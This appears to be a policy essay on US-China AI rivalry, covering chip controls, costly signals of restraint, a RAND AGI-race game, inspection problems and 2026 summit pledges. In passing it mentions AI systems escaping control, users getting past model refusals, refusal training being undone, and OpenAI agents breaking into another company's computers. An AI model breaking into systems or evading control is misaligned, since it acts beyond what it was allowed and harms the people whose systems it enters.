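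DeepSeek then tried to train a successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that persistent technical problems had forced it back to Nvidia for training, while it used Huawei's chips to run the finished model. Running a model is easier than training one, and each Ascend chip used to run models frees an Nvidia chip for training. Chinese chips can therefore help Chinese labs keep up well before the chips are good enough to train the best models. This also weakens the argument for selling Nvidia chips to China, because customers who no longer need Nvidia for everyday work depend on it much less.

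The evidence so far suggests that denying China chips is the better way to slow it down, and gives little support to the idea that selling them will keep it dependent. Denial probably encourages Chinese chipmaking, but Beijing kept H200s out even when Washington was willing to sell them. The most defensible way to sell may be to rent Chinese companies computing power located in the United States. That would still shrink the American lead in compute, though, and Chinese companies might not want to rely on a service that Washington can cut off.

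### Accommodation, commerce or coercion?

The 2022 controls were meant to keep China behind, which makes them containment in a single technology. They were not coercion, which means threatening a rival to make it change its behaviour, because Washington did not offer to lift them if Beijing changed anything. The November rule is also meant to contain China, but it is coercive towards Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries that Washington threatens with penalties.

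China has used minerals coercively, with some success. It restricted magnets in the spring of 2025 and got the H20 chip back on sale. That October it threatened much wider restrictions, and Washington suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. Critics of accommodation can fairly argue that giving way led to more pressure. But Beijing was responding to an American escalation in October, and when Washington escalated again a year later, Beijing did not restrict minerals. Two or three episodes are too few to show whether China is becoming more or less likely to use minerals this way.

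The H20 and H200 decisions were mostly commerce, with some barter, rather than accommodation of China's rise. Washington took a percentage of the sales, which governments that accept a rival's rise don't usually do. It also withheld the best chips and capped the volume. Officials who defended the policy talked about revenue and Chinese dependence on American technology, and did not say that China was entitled to a larger share of the world's computing power.

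The H200 decision still comes closest to accommodation in its effects. If Beijing had let the chips in, Chinese companies could have gained several times the capacity of their biggest known data centre, with American permission. The decision would not count as accommodation under T. V. Paul's definition, because it gave China no new standing and left neither side content. Beijing didn't treat it as a concession either, and it turned down most of the chips and kept objecting to the controls.

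Fearon's model helps explain why none of this came close to a war. Every concession was small or easy to withdraw, and no single shipment shifted the balance of power sharply. But the two governments did not agree to slow the shifts they feared, though Chadefaux says rivals can, and at the May summit they did not even discuss chip controls. China has to decide by 27 January 2027 whether to keep allowing mineral exports, while data centres that serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to get their American licences. Beijing will therefore have to decide before it knows how strictly Washington intends to enforce the licensing rule.

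## Whether promises of restraint can be believed

Each government can check within weeks whether the other is honouring the truce over chips and minerals by seeing whether shipments arrive. A promise about how to use superintelligence would be much harder to trust. It would pose an extreme form of the commitment problem, because the country that made it would have to keep it even after becoming strong enough to ignore complaints.

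In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could make such a promise believable. They assume that it keeps building powerful AI and may gain a decisive strategic advantage, but promises never to use that advantage to destroy another country's independence, which they call trampling. This would concede less than any of the proposals for making room for China, because Beijing would get only some assurance that the Chinese state would survive, and no chips, territory or higher standing. Patell and Guest reject the complaint that reassurance does an adversary a favour, since the purpose of reassurance is to make a preventive war against the United States less likely. They add that during the Cold War Washington sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability when it could have aimed to win a nuclear war.

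An American promise of restraint would also have to cover American companies, because Beijing may not distinguish them from the government. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players, as a sign of American state power, even though DeepMind is based in London.

### Two reasons for doubt

One reason to doubt a promise of restraint is that the country that made it gains more from breaking it as its power grows. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that would restrain Washington today might not do so later. If AI made the American economy many times larger, losing a few hundred billion dollars would hardly matter, and if the United States no longer needed allies, it would not fear their disapproval.

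A state's intentions can also change, which has been called the type shift problem. Models of signalling usually give each state a fixed "type", a set of traits that its rival can't see, such as how much it wants to dominate. But a real state's type can change when voters replace its government, and a leader with modest aims may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. No government has held this kind of power before, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how one would use it.

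American chip policy shows that a government's aims can shift quickly even without superintelligence. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow the sales again.

A game in the paper's appendix shows why an ordinary pledge fails under the power shift problem. Suppose a leader who wants to dominate would gain 100 by doing so, and each side would lose 10 in a preventive war. The leader signs a pledge and would lose 20 in reputation by breaking it. Breaking it would still bring a net gain of 80, compared with nothing for keeping it, so the leader will break it when the time comes. A leader with no wish to dominate signs the same pledge. Both sign because refusing would invite an attack, so Beijing cannot tell from the signature which kind of leader it faces. The pledge works only if the penalty for breaking it is at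 least as large as the gain from dominating, here 100.

The appendix allows one exception, in which an aggressive leader might fear being overtaken so much that leaving the advantage unused looked worse than fighting at once. If the penalty were also at least 110 (the prize plus the cost of war), that leader would refuse to sign, so Beijing could take a signature as evidence that it was not facing such a leader.

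### Paying for a promise

International relations theorists call an act a costly signal if a state with other intentions would find it too burdensome. Patell and Guest use Kai Quek's classification, which sorts these signals by when the state bears the burden and whether its later behaviour changes that burden.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise lower the bill? | An example in AI | Feasible now? |
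|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a state that breaks its word pays | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | Yes |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Spending heavily on research to make models refuse to help conquer a country | Yes |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Paying auditors of military AI year after year | Yes |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, a state that keeps its word gets its stake back | Placing AI chips under another country's control, to forfeit if the promise fails | No, speculative |

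Sunk and installment costs are easy to arrange but do almost nothing to make a promise of restraint believable. If the leader in the example spends 20 on research, dominating brings 80 and restraint brings a loss of 20, the same difference of 100 as before the spending. An aggressive government might even pay these costs more readily than a peaceful one, since it has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war.

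Tying its hands changes a state's incentives only if somebody can penalize it for breaking its promise. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, particularly if the United States profited. Other governments normally hold a state to its word by threatening to treat it worse next time, but a dominant state would have less to fear from them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country that could prosper peacefully would lose a good deal by ruling as a tyrant.

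Chips held abroad are the most promising of the four examples because they don't depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States would house a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the network. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. With most deposits, an aggressive government could wait for repayment and then attack, but chips can stay in place indefinitely because the owner can use them there. A deposit that looks enormous now might still look trivial to a country with superintelligence. Such a country might also take its chips back by force, though it would then have to overcome the rival and the host at once.

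Most of the steps they think Washington could take soon are more detailed ways of limiting its own freedom to act. AI companies already publish model specifications, which describe how they want their systems to behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. The most secret American weapons belong to special access programmes, and the defence secretary can limit reports on some of these programmes to a handful of legislators and staff. Congress could forbid that for weapons that AI helped design.

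Congress could also pass a law requiring the president to consult it before starting an attack. This would help with the problem that intentions change, since a law outlasts the president who signs it. But successive administrations have maintained that air strikes on Libya, Syria and Iran did not need congressional approval, and several bills to reform war powers have failed. One of those bills, from 2014, covered combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. It might not have covered a first strike by AI-enabled weapons, which could be over in a day and involve no soldiers.

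### Taking the option away

A stronger approach than promising restraint would be to make it impossible for the leading power to trample its rival, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to defeat a great power, or that refuse to use them even when their owner orders it. If Beijing could be sure of this, it would not need to trust any American president.

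Governments cannot yet guarantee that their AI systems would refuse to help with conquest. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can easily undo its training to refuse, so the guarantee would be weakest against the government that gave it. AI that is generally good at science might invent a new weapon without having any ability that looks dangerous. A system that refused to help with conquest might still help build a successor that did not refuse. Developers could try to make each generation pass the refusal on to the next, but safety requires that people be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

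Weapons could carry similar limits. An "active shield" would fire only after an enemy had attacked, though its owner might try to trick it with a fake attack and an enemy might try to hide a real one. A simpler limit would depend only on location. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace. Another idea is to cut the power to American military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is a loose precedent for this, because it provided for UN sanctions to return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

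Patell and Guest admit that governments are far from accepting such mechanisms, and they doubt whether the United States should give up so much control over its own forces. Even limits built into AI chips, the least unusual of these ideas, may need several more years of development.

### How much reassurance is enough

The task is easier if Beijing is unsure about the danger, because a rival in the game attacks if the chance of trampling, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the losses from a preventive war. To see trampling as certain, Chinese leaders would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that Washington would use it to destroy them.

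Suppose Chinese leaders put those three chances at 50%, 60% and 40%, which together make trampling 12% likely. If trampling would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, attacking makes sense when the chance of trampling is above 10%. Lowering the last estimate to 30% reduces the chance of trampling to 9%, and they hold back. If a preventive war would probably become nuclear, trampling might be only twice as bad as the war, and they would hold back at any chance below 50%.

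This is the best argument for modest measures, but it has two weaknesses. In the same game, an ordinary pledge provides no information, because an aggressive government would make it too. The last estimate should therefore fall only in response to something that constrains the president. Reassurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons are close. If those rules raised the first estimate from 50% to 60%, the total would be 10.8%, and the attack would make sense again.

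### A promise not to race

Restraint of this kind matters only once one country has won the race. The two governments could also promise not to race in the first place. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the governments would keep such a promise.

In their game, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a careful pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The game has four quantities:

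- A is what the first country to develop AGI receives.
- B is the smaller amount the other country receives.
- x is a careful country's chance of being first when its rival accelerates, which is below one half.
- c is the harm that both countries suffer if either accelerates, for example from an AI system that escapes control.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore changes a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, accelerating adds 20 before subtracting c. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

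| | Harm of 10, rival careful | Harm of 10, rival accelerates | Harm of 30, rival careful | Harm of 30, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerated | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

With a harm of 10, each government does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 50 when they could have had 60 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither has reason to keep a promise to be careful. With a harm of 30, each does best to be careful if its rival is careful and to race if its rival races. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. In this example, a government should be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. Even when both would like to keep the agreement, each therefore needs good evidence that the other will keep it too.

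RAND then lets the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. In such a round each country earns C if both are careful and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. Suppose both governments threaten to accelerate for good after the first breach. Care then holds if

[p/(1 − p)](C − D) + c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

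If the harm is 10, C is 5, D is 4 and F is 7, then without the threat each country would do better to accelerate at any value of p. With the threat, both stay careful as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below about 48%. RAND assumes this chance is constant, but it would presumably rise as AI improved. The threat would then weaken just as AGI came close, and both governments could foresee this.

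The model assumes that the two governments agree about the benefits and the risks, which they may not. It also leaves out the chance that the second country gains by copying the first, or that an accident caused by haste turns the public against AI and slows the country that hurried. Despite these simplifications, its most useful lesson still holds, which is that persuading both governments that c is large does more to make cooperation stable than appealing to their goodwill. Meetings between Chinese and American scientists, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety that Werbach describes, may help persuade them. Punishment requires each side to notice when the other has sped up.

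### Why inspection is hard

Broken promises are hard to notice because AI looks much the same whatever its purpose. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, which covers technologies that are used throughout the economy and the armed forces and whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors can't confirm that a government is obeying the rules without seeing its code, data and plans, which would expose its military weaknesses and its companies' secrets.

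Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI. A visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft, so states could let inspectors in at a tolerable risk to their security. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency are mistaken.

One proposal is for the leading states and companies to agree to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Military systems might carry a cryptographic mark, run on distinct hardware and keep a record of their reasoning that auditors could read. The superpowers made a similar distinction during the Cold War without planning to. In the 1960s they launched long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s they had moved the missiles into underground silos for protection and kept the space rockets above ground, so anyone with a satellite could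 tell them apart. Companies might accept such rules for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

Vaynman and Volpe note in a footnote that this arrangement can work only if secret advantages are short-lived and cheating does not bring a large advantage. In particular, being first to AGI must not let a country eliminate its adversaries. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, these conditions do not hold and the arrangement fails. It would work best if AI develops gradually, as the evidence so far suggests, but Washington and Beijing would then also have less to fear from each other.

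A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on its use, because a government could estimate the size of a rival's large data centres from satellite photographs, as Epoch AI did with Huawei's. But it could not tell whether the chips inside were being used to run a shopping service or plan an attack.

### A promise not to attack

The weaker power also has a promise to make, which it would give under Mazarr's proposal that both sides pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. He wants Washington to make the pledge official doctrine, be more open about its work, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others. He accepts that there is too little trust for pledges to solve the problem alone, but sees them as a base for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

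A leading country could promise not to conquer its rival, and in exchange the rival could promise not to sabotage the leader in the meantime. Either breach would be hard to prove early, because sabotage can look like an accident and preparations for conquest can look like research.

However, Mazarr's advice to conceal and disperse American AI infrastructure would make an American promise of restraint harder to check. Beijing would have to rule out secret data centres before it could believe the promise, and it couldn't do that if the United States hid its infrastructure. A partial solution comes from the Cold War, when each superpower hid its submarines but let the other count its missile silos. A country could similarly declare its total computing power but hide where some of it was.

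### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have already exchanged some promises about AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government announced this in its own account of the meeting, although Werbach calls it a signed agreement.

Trump and Xi discussed AI safety and working together on shared standards in Beijing in May 2026, but Stan reports that they reached no agreement.

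In September the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next session in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Officials had discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit, in exchanges that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, but that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

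ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no major breakthroughs and said the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working groups as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' friendship. That would help with the type shift problem, since officials who meet regularly can carry an understanding from one government to the next.

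The details were still missing two months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the session as due that month. Neither government appears to have since announced that it took place.

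The promise made at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November was the most ambitious and the least clear. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI. Reuters reports that in the same interview he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first rule would forbid an air-defence system from firing by itself at an incoming missile. Neither settles whether an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved.

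Outsiders know about this promise mainly from Bessent. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), puts an action plan for the whole relationship and trade talks ahead of anything about AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weak source because it compiles other outlets' reports, the leaders agreed to set some basic limits for AI safety, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

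Vague understandings can do harm when the parties remember them differently. Beijing complained that the November chip rule broke a consensus, but the governments had published no text that could show whether it did. The Shenzhen understanding could cause a similar quarrel over weapons. Officials may have a fuller version in private, but outsiders couldn't hold either government to it.

### Obstacles at home

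A formal US treaty on AI would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which the arbitration treaty with Britain failed to win in 1897. Many members of Congress oppose concessions to China, and Trump opposes global rules for AI. A president can avoid the Senate by making an informal agreement, but the next president can then drop it. The administration is also divided. After Shenzhen, Bessent had to play down his public differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected Washington's shifting politics to strain the détente. Beijing may reasonably be unsure which of these officials' promises will still hold in a year.

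Bessent said that competition would not affect the military safeguards, and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In terms of the RAND game, he values being first highly and sees more danger in Chinese AI itself than in the speed of the race. A government with those beliefs would tend to accelerate.

China has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Xi faces no term limit, so his intentions may be steadier than those of a series of American presidents. His government can also control its companies more easily. Werbach notes that China has adopted more AI laws than the United States, assesses public chatbots before licensing them and requires companies to register algorithms. Beijing could probably enforce a promise that Chinese labs would slow down.

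China would have more trouble proving that it will keep such a promise, because it has no independent legislature or press to expose a breach and no voters who could punish one. Patell and Guest write only about American promises and leave the Chinese version to later research, but several of their near-term measures depend on a congress that can say no. Beijing would have to rely more on measures foreigners can observe, such as inspections or chips held abroad. Its officials are also suspicious of calls for restraint. They described the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering, and a government that thinks a rival is using safety to keep it behind will view requests for inspection with the same suspicion.

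### Scoring the promises

The theory suggests asking whether the governments gave anything up to make each agreement, and whether either could tell if the other broke it. The trade truce is included for comparison.

| Agreement | Cost of making it | Could the other side see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Almost none, as neither government seems to want AI to launch its weapons | Not before a launch, because the software is secret |
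| Beijing talks, May 2026 | None, and no promise resulted | There was nothing to break |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Some officials' time | Yes, a missed meeting is obvious |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Little to open, more to use, since a warning admits a failure | Only if the incident came to light some other way |
| Memorandum on military crises, agreed in principle in September 2026 | Little, and the governments had not yet concluded it | Partly, since an unanswered call is obvious |
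| Humans in military AI decisions, November 2026 | None so far, possibly a lot in a war, where waiting for a person slows a weapon | Hardly, because a weapon may look the same with or without a human in charge |
| Trade truce on minerals and tariffs, since October 2025 | Real, as each side set aside controls that hurt the other | Yes, within weeks |

The AI promises are not very credible, because those that matter most for war are the hardest to check. The easiest to check is a promise to hold a meeting. Trump and Xi could make the promises more credible at little sacrifice by publishing a text of the Shenzhen understanding that defines "involved" and lists the weapons it covers. The text would limit their freedom somewhat and quickly show whether they had agreed on the same thing. Vaynman and Volpe's readable records could later give inspectors something to examine, if both armed forces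 adopted them.

The promises of restraint in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty were relatively credible because the signatories scrapped warships they had already paid for, and because a battleship under construction is hard to hide. No government has yet offered to give up anything comparable in AI.

The incident channel may be the first real test. Suppose an AI system at a Chinese lab broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If Beijing warned Washington before anyone else noticed, it would embarrass itself and reveal something about its technology. An aggressive government might accept those drawbacks too, so the warning would not prove good intentions. But it would show that Beijing was willing to report bad news through the channel, which would give Washington some reason to respond to the next message.
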